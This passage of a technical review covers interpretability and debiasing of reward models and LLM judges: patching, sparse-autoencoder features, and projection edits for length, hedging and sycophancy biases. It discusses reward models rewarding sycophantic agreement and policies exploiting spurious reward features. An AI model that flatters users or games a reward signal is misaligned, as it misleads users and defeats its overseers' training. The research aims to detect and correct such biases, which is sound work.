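The very large early effects need a different explanation, because replacing the output of layer 0 at every position is nearly the same as replacing the words themselves. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found very high patching scores at layer 0 when it patched all token positions together, but excluded that layer from its conclusions because the scores reflected the different wording of the two prompts.

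Replacing one answer with the other entirely would change the score only by the gap between their scores, which averages 6.4 for helpfulness in Skywork. Unless this pair was very unusual, an effect of 30.31 means that the patch did more than swap the answers. The patched network combines one answer's word vectors with the first MLP's output for another, which no real text would produce. The problem also appears above the lowest layers. On the correctness pair, an attention module in layer 11 had an effect of 15.75, against an average gap of 4.5. Nadaf's library includes a check that flags activations far outside their normal range, but the comparison used the patcher without it.

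The comparison also uses only the first pair in each of three categories, whereas the lens readings use roughly 695 pairs. Nadaf says the individual correlations are only point estimates, but considers the overall conclusion robust because it held across six combinations of model and category. However, all six used the same patching procedure, so a flaw in it could affect them all. The results justify his practical advice not to treat attribution as causal evidence, but they are weak evidence that reward models contain much redundancy.

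### Concept directions and bias probes

Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts, including agreement and verbosity, and added multiples of each to Skywork's hidden state. The reward rose linearly with the amount added. One unit of the agreement direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.340 with w_r, raised the score by about 1.00, and one unit of the verbosity direction (cosine similarity 0.323) raised it by 0.91.

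At the final layer, the library's default, this result is almost guaranteed. Adding αv to h changes w_r · h by α(w_r · v), which is linear in α. For all six concepts, the slope divided by the cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0, so the slopes give almost the same information as the cosines. The confidence and hedging directions both point towards higher reward, with cosines of 0.261 and 0.245, even though the concepts are near opposites. The six directions probably share something else, such as better writing in the positive examples.

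The library's bias probes seem to contradict these directions. The verbosity and agreement directions both raise Skywork's reward, but in the probes Skywork scored longer versions of an answer lower and penalised sycophantic answers heavily. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That may be right, but the sycophancy result comes from two pairs and the length result from three.

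The probes use Cohen's d, the mean score difference divided by its standard deviation, which is unreliable with so few cases. If a bias lowers two scores by 1.0 and 1.2, d is about −7.8. If it lowers them by 1 and 3, the average penalty is larger but d is only about −1.4. The repetition probe used a single pair and returned infinity. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias. Until someone runs them, the reported finding that Skywork penalises confident wording while ArmoRM rewards it is tentative.

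### Choosing a component to repair

Neither ranking identifies a good component for a developer to modify. The last MLP contributes to nearly every comparison, so weakening it would affect correct comparisons as well as incorrect ones. Damaging the first MLP would impair the model's processing of any text.

A better search for a length bias needs pairs of answers that are equally correct but differ in wordiness, because patching can only find components that respond to whatever differs between the two inputs. The researcher needs to match activations by their role in the text, and in particular to match the last token of one input with the last token of the other. A component responsible for the bias should also have little effect on pairs that differ only in correctness.

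Redundancy also affects the repair. Suppose E in the invented network detects length instead of correctness. Deleting A removes only 0.6 of the 2.0-point bias, and an attribution run on the repaired model would then show B as the main source. Deleting E removes the whole bias, along with anything useful that other components take from E. An edit at the reward head avoids this problem because both pathways have already written their contributions there.

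Testing every component by patching is slow, so a faster first screen helps. Attribution patching estimates each component's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output. This covers all components in a few passes and, unlike plain attribution, includes their effects through later layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared its rankings with those from real patching in language models and found rank correlations (Kendall's τ) from 0.35 to 0.72. Attribution patching can therefore miss important components, such as one attention head that ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the approximation.

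Any candidate component also needs a random control. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) looked at cases where a suggested answer had changed a language model's choice. Patching three attention heads that read the suggestion reversed 17 of 76 such changes, but patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10.

### What the analysis costs and which models it reaches

On one A100 GPU, the reward lens takes about 5 seconds per pair, attribution 10 seconds and the full set of bias probes 5 minutes. Patching every module takes about 30 minutes per pair, so patching all 695 pairs would take about two weeks. Much of the patching time is probably overhead. Nadaf lists the lens at two forward passes and patching at two per module, so at the lens's speed, patching 64 modules would take less than six minutes per pair. Training a sparse autoencoder takes 8 to 24 hours per layer, or 11 to 32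 days for all 32 layers in sequence.

All of these tools need the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply them to the private reward models that leading AI companies train with. For open models with a linear head, the library usually works without new code. Multi-objective heads are harder to analyze. ArmoRM's objective weights change with the prompt, and the model then applies a further correction, so it has no fixed w_r. A researcher can study the 19 directions separately or use the average as an approximation. If the head is nonlinear, the additive split doesn't apply.

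The library only partly supports process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. It can analyse the score for a given step, but it can't find where steps begin and end or track how quality accumulates across them. Generative judges, which are language models that write out a rating or a verdict, have no scalar head.

### Circuits in reward models and judges

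As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a circuit, in the strict sense, for a reward model with a scalar head. The closest work identifies sets of neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. They selected the most active 10% of neurons for each objective and found that the two sets overlapped heavily.

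They then switched off groups of neurons in the models trained on both objectives. Switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective never lowered it by more than 1.2 points. Judging by the reported overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either specific group, which explains only part of the difference in accuracy loss.

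Tanwar and Atanasova also patched the shared neurons with activations from the single-objective models. On harmlessness tasks, activations from the helpful and harmless models tended to push the combined model in opposite directions, whereas with random neurons they tended to push it in the same direction. The conflict was barely visible on helpfulness tasks. If the finding extends to larger models, a developer can't fix one objective by deleting its most influential neurons, because the other objective depends on them too.

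Judges have received a fuller treatment. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, get around the missing head by computing an expected rating:

EV = Σ k · P(rating = k)

A judge that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a rating of 4 and 0.3 to a rating of 5 has an expected rating of 4.3. This single number varies smoothly, so researchers can trace it much like a reward. Feldhus and colleagues built pairs of prompts with matching token lengths, which avoids the token-alignment problem in Nadaf's comparison. They used gradients to rank the connections between components, then ran the model on the wrong-rating prompt and restored the top-ranked connections.

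In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating, while restoring random connections recovered almost none. One of the failures was Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench, a preference dataset, where recovery stayed near zero.

Feldhus and colleagues wanted to explain why a judge's verdict changes with the answer format. Gemma-3-12B, for instance, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. They found components shared by the rating and yes/no circuits, plus late attention heads specific to each format. They conclude that the judgement is stable and that the format-specific stage distorts it.

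Their transfer test clearly supports this in only one model. They took the shared components' activations from a prompt with a top rating and inserted them into a yes/no prompt that should have produced a "no". On RewardBench, this flipped the verdict in every pair for Qwen2.5-7B, in 41% for Qwen2.5-14B and in 5–22% for the other three models. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the lower rates to a more selective output stage, but acknowledge that the shared components may encode the judgement differently for each format.

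These circuits show how a judge arrives at a rating, but they don't separate any bias from the rest of the rating. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) study bias directly in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, using answers that differ only in surface cues such as a claimed author or added wordiness. They found directions in the hidden state that raise or lower a judge's score, with effects about ten times those of random directions. They do not claim that these directions normally produce the judge's biased scores, and note that testing this would require tracing the pathways between components.

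## Finding the features a reward model responds to

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a finer breakdown of a reward model than a ranking of attention modules and MLPs, because its features are, ideally, narrow enough to name. Even if the ranking were reliable, a developer couldn't use it to tell whether the model rewards correct answers or long ones.

### Training an autoencoder on a reward model

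The researcher runs the reward model over a large body of text, saves the hidden states at one layer, and trains the SAE on them. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) used 125 million tokens of web text and dialogues. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used only dialogues, from Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset. The SAE is unlikely to learn a separate feature for a property that rarely occurs in its training text.

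The reward head takes only the hidden state at an answer's last token as input, so an SAE trained on every token uses much of its dictionary to represent hidden states that are not inputs to the head.

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, so researchers can sometimes reuse an SAE trained on that original model instead of training a new one. *SteerRM* (2026), which suppresses features at scoring time, did this. Residual-stream SAEs reconstructed both models' hidden states about equally well and barely changed the reward, but SAEs for MLP outputs transferred less reliably. A reused SAE may also lack features for anything the network learned only during reward training.

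### Splitting the score into features

An SAE reconstructs the hidden state as Σ f_i d_i + b_dec, where f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its direction and b_dec is a constant vector. Putting this into the reward head gives

r ≈ Σ f_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · b_dec + b

Nadaf calls w_r · d_i the feature's reward alignment. It depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it for every feature without running the model on any text.

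Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale. Answer A explains what happens to the starch and links to a source. Answer B is vague but thanks the user warmly for the question. Three invented features account for most of the difference in score:

| Feature | Alignment with w_r | Activation on A | Activation on B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
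| Thanks the user | 0.3 | 0 | 3.0 | −0.90 |
| Contains a web address | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.40 |

The contributions add up to −0.55, so B should win by 0.55. If the reward model's real gap is 0.40 in B's favour, the 0.15 difference comes from parts of the hidden state that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Removing the contribution from thanking the user would put A ahead by 0.50.

The split works this simply only at the final hidden state with the normalisation held fixed. At layer 16 of 32, later layers transform each feature, and w_r · d_i does not include the effect of those transformations. To measure it, the researcher has to remove the feature and rerun the rest of the network.

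Reconstruction error is a problem at any layer. SAE training penalises errors in all directions equally, so an error along w_r can be a tiny share of the total but still large compared with the difference in reward between two answers. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest adding the reward difference to the SAE's training loss. Nadaf lists SAE error among the field's unsolved problems. His library can compute the split, but he has not yet tested whether a few features account for most of the reward.

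### How features get their names

To name a feature, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of sentences with their activations and asked for a short explanation and a consistency score from 1 to 5. *SAFER* (2025) also rates features for relevance to safety and keeps only those with the top score.

An early project by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, posted on the online forum LessWrong, showed how the sample of texts can distort the names given to features. They trained Pythia language models of 70 to 410 million parameters to earn a known reward, such as points for words with positive sentiment, and looked for traces of that reward in the tuned models' features. They did not have a reward model with a scalar head. To filter out accidents of SAE training, they kept only features that appeared in two SAEs of different sizes. They checked each feature's description by having GPT-4 use it to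 predict the feature's activations.

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues tuned the smallest model to write positive film reviews. GPT-4 then described 21 of 50 features in the tuned model, and 13 of 50 in the untuned model, as detecting opinions about films. The count in the untuned model makes it less clear that the 21 features reflect the reward. Marks and colleagues thought it highly improbable that the untuned model had so many such features, and attributed the count to the sample, which consisted of film reviews. In such a sample, a feature that detects negative opinions of any kind would look like a film-review feature.

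Some of Zhang and colleagues' labels raise similar doubts. They label feature 60427 "Ethical considerations", but one of its three printed examples is a stock offer to answer further questions. Feature 58353 is labeled "Calculations and programming", and two of its three examples end with a boxed final answer. The third, about reusable code, also appears under feature 5500, "General advice". The labels may be right, but a developer would be much more worried if feature 58353 rewarded boxed answers instead of calculation.

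### Crude cues in an older preference model

Riggs and Brinkmann applied SAEs to a preference model, another name for a reward model. It was built on GPT-J, an older language model with about seven billion parameters, and trained on HH. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features at each of six layers. They used attribution patching to shortlist 300 features, then removed these one at a time and measured the change in reward.

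Several of the features responded to crude cues. One was active when the assistant said "I don't know", and removing it raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score for web addresses so much that an answer with a made-up address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and so did conceding that the user was right.

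Riggs and Brinkmann tested these cues by writing new answers, which provides stronger evidence than a list of activating texts. Removing the features usually moved the scores in the expected direction but rarely eliminated the difference between them. The penalty remained even after they removed the five strongest web-address features. Other features may carry the same information, or the SAEs may have missed part of it. The SAEs for later layers were less interpretable and reconstructed the hidden states poorly.

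The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, so it could easily miss a cue with a small effect on many answers. One reader of the post asked whether people would find the same cues just by reading high-scoring answers. Riggs thought features would help isolate a cue's effect, but no one ran the comparison.

### SARM: a reward computed from features

Zhang and colleagues avoid the reconstruction problem by building a reward model directly on SAE features. They call it SARM, for Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model. They first train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million sequences of web text and only the last token of each sentence. They then discard the layers above it, freeze the SAE's encoder and attach a linear head:

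r = Σ z_i w_i

Here z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its learned weight. The last step trains the head and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The split into features is now exact because the score is computed from the features alone.

SARM explains only its own scores, so a developer can't use it to find out why an existing reward model fails. The layers below the encoder also keep learning, so a feature can start activating for new reasons. Zhang and colleagues name the features once this training is finished, which helps. However, their examples for the named features include sentences that open an answer, while the score uses only features at an answer's final token, where a feature could mean something different.

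The 4.3-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test set. The best competitor, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 72.5, and Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, an ordinary reward model, scored 71.8. About two-thirds of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from one of the six categories, which tests how models handle ties. Two smaller SARMs scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every ordinary reward model in the comparison.

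These results show that a reward model built on features can be competitive, but not that the features improve it. Testing that would require a comparison with an ordinary linear head on the same shortened network, trained on the same data. The closest test replaced the SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of equal size, which lowered the score to 68.4, so the pretrained features seem to help. But 68.4 is still above ArmoRM's 66.5, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model's features are meaningful.

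Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing a feature's weight changes preferences as intended. They chose the feature most closely associated with safe answers in another dataset, RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. The scores of preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly. All other scores barely moved, including those of rejected answers to the same questions.

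Multiplying w_i by c adds (c − 1) w_i z_i to each score, so some shift is guaranteed wherever the feature is active. The more informative result is that the feature is active mainly on safe answers, even in a dataset that wasn't used to choose it, which is encouraging for targeted edits. But the preferred answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal, so the feature might detect refusal wording instead of safety. If so, a larger weight would also reward refusing harmless requests, and a standard test set probably contains few of those refusals. The experiment measured shifts in scores, not how many preferences changed or whether people agreed with the new ones.

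### SparseRM: a small scorer on selected directions

SARM still requires training half a language model. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses a publicly available SAE. It compares how often each feature is active on preferred and rejected answers, then keeps the 128 features most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. It takes the dot product of the last token's hidden state with each of the 256 feature directions, and a small neural network turns the results into a score.

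SparseRM was trained on about 1,000 preference pairs for each of three tasks, two on safety and one, TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions. With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, it was more accurate on TruthfulQA than all four fine-tuned reward models it was compared with, and more accurate than most of them on the safety tasks, with less than 1% as many trained parameters. However, the larger models had little training data with only 1,000 pairs, so these results are mainly evidence that SparseRM needs less data.

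Liu and colleagues also varied what the small network receives, which shows how much the features themselves contribute. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
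| SAE feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Using random directions instead of the chosen features lowers accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, so most of the accuracy comes from the language model's hidden state.

Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions work better on unfamiliar text. When they used reward models to filter training pairs for a policy, the policies trained with SparseRM scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained with the whole-hidden-state version. On SafeRLHF, 1.2 points is 12 of the 1,000 test answers, which could be chance.

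SparseRM has no equivalent of SARM's weight edit, because its scoring network is nonlinear and no feature has a single weight to change. The network receives the dot product of a hidden state with a feature's direction, which can be large when the feature is inactive, so a correct label for the feature may not describe that input.

### When a feature tracks something else

SparseRM selects any feature that is more common in preferred answers, whatever the reason. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show the danger of this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took solutions that models had written during reinforcement learning and labelled 1,000 with high rewards "good reasoning" and 1,000 with low rewards "bad reasoning". They then trained an SAE on the hidden states these solutions produced in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model.

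Some features separated the two groups very well. The selected features had a silhouette score of 0.79, compared with 0.005 for all 16,384 features together, on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and 0 means overlapping ones. This separation alone does not show that the selected features are the model's representation of good reasoning.

Nagilla and colleagues then checked whether simpler cues could explain the result. Among the good solutions, 99% contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. A classifier given only the length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was closed reached an AUC of 0.70. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random good solution above a random bad one, so random guessing scores 0.5.) A simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.75 on held-out solutions. A general-purpose SAE, trained on ordinary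 text, did not separate good solutions from bad ones at all. The researchers conclude that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

The controls clearly undermine the "good reasoning" label, but they support the "completeness" label less well. When Nagilla and colleagues removed digits and answer-formatting words, the word classifier's cross-validated AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83, so something else in the wording must also distinguish the groups, perhaps the subject of the problems. The 0.70 is also uncertain, with a reported spread of 0.20.

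A better test would vary completeness and correctness separately. For each problem, the researcher would write complete and incomplete versions of a correct solution and an incorrect one, then record the feature's activation on all four. A completeness feature would be equally active on the complete correct solution and the complete incorrect one.

### Features on unfamiliar data

A feature's label can be accurate on one dataset and wrong on another. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a neuron in a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. On that data, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well, and distinguishing between the two labels requires new examples. They also cite a real case in which a refusal feature found with chat data did not generalize to web text.

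Features can be hard to reproduce even on similar data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* used SAEs to describe what preference datasets reward and reported a small number of interpretable features across seven datasets. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) tried to reproduce such features using a different model to represent the text. Many of the resulting features were strongly correlated and had nearly identical descriptions. Getting features that were both readable and useful required adding a classification task to the SAE's training.

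*Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives a more favourable result. GPT-4o reworded pairs of answers, keeping their meaning, until the reward model reversed its preference. A classifier that used SAE features from a Skywork model distinguished these pairs from untouched ones with 94.6% accuracy, while one that used raw hidden states managed 50.9%. The gap was much smaller on TruthfulQA, which was not part of the SAE's training data, at 85.3% against 68.1%. Because GPT-4o had rewritten every reversed pair and none of the untouched ones, the classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording rather than the cause of the reversal. Rewritten pairs that did not reverse the preference would make a better comparison.

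During optimisation, the policy may also produce text unlike anything in the SAE's training data, and the SAE may have no dedicated feature for an exploit that appears in that text.

### Present, used or mistaken

Calling a feature "spurious" often means claiming that the network represents some property, that the score depends on it, and that this dependence is a mistake. Each claim needs its own evidence, as the web-address features in the GPT-J model show.

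To show that the network represents web addresses, a researcher needs to find a feature that is active on answers with addresses and inactive on matched answers without them. The feature should behave the same way on new data from a different source, and it should respond to the addresses themselves rather than to things that often accompany them, such as lists or technical subjects.

To show that the reward depends on a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the reward, using random features as a control. At the final layer, the feature's direct contribution can be calculated from its activation and its alignment with the reward direction. It also helps to edit the text itself, for example by adding an address, because a policy can exploit a feature only through what it writes. Riggs and Brinkmann found features for film titles and famous names that seemed to affect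 the reward, but they could not use them to produce answers that scored higher than they deserved.

Neither result shows that penalising web addresses is wrong. One reader counted the HH training pairs in which only one answer contained "https://". Annotators rejected the answer with the address in 940 pairs and preferred it in 199, so a rule against web addresses would agree with their choice in about 83% of these pairs. They may have disliked the links themselves, or they may have rejected those answers because the links were invented or the rest of the answer was poor.

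Whether to keep the penalty on links depends on what people want the score to reward, so more analysis of the network can't settle it. People could compare answers that differ only in a link, some with real links and some with invented ones, or the developer could write a rule. A developer whose assistant cannot check links might want to keep the penalty, while one building a research assistant would probably want to remove it, even if both had the same reward model.

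## Removing a bias direction from a finished reward model

Once a developer decides that a reward model shouldn't respond to some property, the easiest repair is to remove that property's direction from the last hidden state. This takes a few hundred example answers and no retraining, and because the edit is made at the last hidden state, no backup component comes after it to restore the bias. Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) remove the direction with null-space projection.

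### From paired answers to a new reward head

The researcher first writes pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted property. For hedging, one answer begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the other states the same answer directly. The reward model reads both, and the researcher records the hidden state at the last token, takes the difference of means and scales it to length 1. Calling the result p, the repaired hidden state is

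h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Here α sets how much of the component along p to subtract, and α = 1 removes all of it. To remove several biases at once, Fein and colleagues first make the bias directions perpendicular to each other so that they don't subtract any shared part twice.

Putting h′ into a linear reward head gives

w_r · h′ = w_r · h − α (p · h)(w_r · p) = [ w_r − α (w_r · p) p ] · h

The projection therefore produces the same scores as leaving the hidden state alone and replacing w_r with the vector in square brackets.

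An invented model with two-dimensional hidden states shows what can go wrong. The first number in each state tracks quality, the second tracks length, and w_r = (2, 1).

| Answer | Hidden state | Original score | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | (1.0, 0.2) | 2.20 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| Long and wrong | (0.6, 1.4) | 2.60 | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Long, correct and better explained | (1.2, 1.2) | 3.60 | 2.40 | 0.24 |

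The original model ranks the long wrong answer above the short correct one. Removing the pure length direction (0, 1) changes the head to (2, 0) and corrects the order. But if the longer answers in the researcher's pairs were also better explained, the difference of means would point partly towards quality, say to (0.6, 0.8), and the new head would be (0.8, −0.6). This head puts 60% less weight on quality and penalises length, so it ranks the best answer below the short one. If p pointed exactly along w_r, the edit would leave a head of zeros and every answer would tie.

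At α = 1 the new head is perpendicular to p, so the average score difference between the two halves of the researcher's own pairs is exactly zero. This is true whether or not the repair works, so the repair has to be tested on other questions.

### Length and hedging in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested three recent Skywork models, one from the research institute AllenAI and an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model. For length, each model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. The correct ones came in a concise version averaging 171 words and a padded version averaging 477. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which the model preferred the correct solution:

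| Model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The four newer models score padded solutions lower than concise ones, while the DeBERTa model scores them higher. Projection closes most of this gap in every model except Skywork-Llama-8B, where the change is too small to be statistically significant. The DeBERTa result also shows a limit of debiasing. That model had been picking correct solutions because they were long, and without the length cue its accuracy is slightly below chance.

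Whether a reward model favours longer or shorter answers depends on the answers it is scoring. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, all four newer models gave higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, though this may be partly because the longer answers were better. The projection raised the correlation for the AllenAI model from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret this increase as partly reversing the model's overcorrection, which fits the maths results. However, a developer who looked only at RewardBench 2 would conclude that the edit had made a length bias worse.

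Hedging had larger effects. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 30.6 in the worst model. Projecting out the bias direction brought the penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

The edit also revealed a useful signal, in that Skywork-Llama-8B now favours directness mainly when it can identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the model originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version in 99.7% of cases where it could identify the answer and 98.6% of cases where it could not. After projection, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. However, this means the model prefers a needless hedge in about a third of the cases where it can identify the answer, and by Fein and colleagues' standard, a direct correct answer should never score below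 a hedged one.

Projection reduced position bias less consistently. In multiple-choice maths questions, it cut the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across positions of the correct option from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation went from 7.6 to 7.7.

### How strong the edit should be

A calibration test shows why one strength doesn't suit every model. Fein and colleagues recorded whether a reward model gave the correct option its highest score. They then added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and noted which version scored best. In a well-calibrated model, the top-scoring confidence level should be higher on questions the model gets right.

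At full strength (α = 1), removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, the best result for any model. The same edit lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.271 to 0.102 in the AllenAI model. The likely reason is the kind of overlap shown in the two-dimensional example. In a model that already links confident wording to correct answers, the confidence directions carry real information, which the edit removes along with the bias.

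Removing half of the component (α = 0.5) did not lower the correlation in any of the five models, and it raised the correlation to 0.332 in the AllenAI model. At α = 1.5, which reverses the component and halves its size, the correlation was close to zero in every model. Fein and colleagues give no rule for choosing α in advance, so a developer would need labelled questions to tune it.

### Ranking accuracy and best-of-N

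The edits lowered general ranking accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit and 69.3% after the length, position and hedging edits together. Fein and colleagues call this statistically "non-inferior", but they allow a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The largest single loss was 2.2 points.

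In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the combined edit left ranking accuracy at 85.4% but roughly halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, from 10.7 to 5.5, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. If every gap shrank by the same factor, training a policy on the edited scores would have about the same effect as doubling the KL penalty β. A developer who kept the old β would get a policy that stayed closer to the reference model, and might attribute the difference to removing the bias rather than to the smaller gaps.

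Best-of-N selection avoids this problem. Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model and let each reward model choose one. For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, they built new length directions from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt. Removing these directions reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. A judge that adjusts for length preferred the edited model's choices slightly more often than the original's for four reward models (51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons), but less often for the AllenAI model (46.2%). Removing these directions is riskier than removing the maths ones, because the longest and shortest answers to a request can also differ in quality.

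On maths problems, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models each changed by at most 0.2 points. In those models, score and length were already nearly unrelated among the sampled solutions, with correlations between −0.024 and 0.030. The strong penalty on deliberately padded solutions therefore hardly affected the choice among ordinary ones, so removing it made little difference.

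Projection did better than a competing method that estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that effect. The competing method averaged 61.2% on the maths problems, below the unedited models. It removed the correlation between length and reward across the whole dataset, but often left or created one among the answers to a single prompt, which are the answers best-of-N compares.

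### Agreement with the user

Projection failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question, and kept only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favored it in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. The AllenAI model did so in 58%, although it is much stronger than DeBERTa.

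The researchers then built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion and projected it out. On multiple-choice maths questions that the AllenAI model got wrong without a suggestion, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 27.6% of the time after projection, down from 96.3%. The model also followed wrong suggestions more often, in 88.7% of cases instead of 75.6%. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions less often, in 16.0% of cases instead of 36.5%, but its use of correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

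The edit's formula helps explain this, because it changes the reward for a given amount of agreement equally whether the user is right or wrong. A linear head could penalize only false agreement if the last hidden state had a separate direction for it, but Fein and colleagues found little sign of one. Whether the loss of helpful agreement counts as damage depends on how the reward model is used. A developer may not want its scores to depend on users' hints at all, but in specialist fields the user may be right more often than the model.

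### Biases that resist a linear edit

Fein and colleagues class length, hedging and position as "low-complexity" biases, which one direction or a few can largely capture. They consider "high-complexity" biases, such as sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles, too entangled with useful signals to remove this way. They measured style by how much more probable a text is under one language model than under nine others. This measure's correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's preference for text typical of Qwen2.5-7B.

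To support the division, they trained a linear classifier to detect each bias in the last hidden state, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. If one direction holds all the information about a bias, the first classifier's AUC should be near 1 and the second's near 0.5.

| Bias | First AUC, five models | Second AUC, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
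| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Length and hedging fit the low-complexity description well, except for length in the smallest Skywork model (the 0.77). The distinction between position and style is less clear. Both have middling first scores that drop close to chance after one removal, and Fein and colleagues don't report trying to project style out of a reward model.

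The sycophancy row reports a different kind of test from the other rows. For hedging, the classifier had to tell hedged answers from direct ones, whereas for sycophancy it had to tell agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. Agreement itself may well lie along a single direction, and Fein and colleagues suggest that both kinds share one. Sycophancy is hard to correct because developers want to keep some agreement and remove the rest. Length would be just as hard for a developer who wanted to penalise padding but reward thorough explanation.

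### An earlier penalty on sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried to target only the harmful kind of agreement. They trained a probe on about 400 examples to produce a sycophancy score S from the reward model's activations. In the examples with factual answers, agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. They then subtracted the score from the reward:

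R̂ = R − λS

They set λ so that, among answers to the same prompt, λS typically varied three-quarters as much as R. If their probe had read the last hidden state, this correction would also have been an edit to w_r, with λ rather than a projection determining its size. They chose layer 16 because the probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly there.

Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty by asking for comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. When best-of-N sampling used UltraRM, an open reward model, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely as N rose to 32. With the penalty, the comments followed it less closely. A second model, Starling-RM, already discouraged this behaviour, and the penalty strengthened the effect. Because opinions about poems have no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the penalty also discourages agreement with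 a user who is right. Papadatos and Freedman left the penalty's effect on performance to future work.

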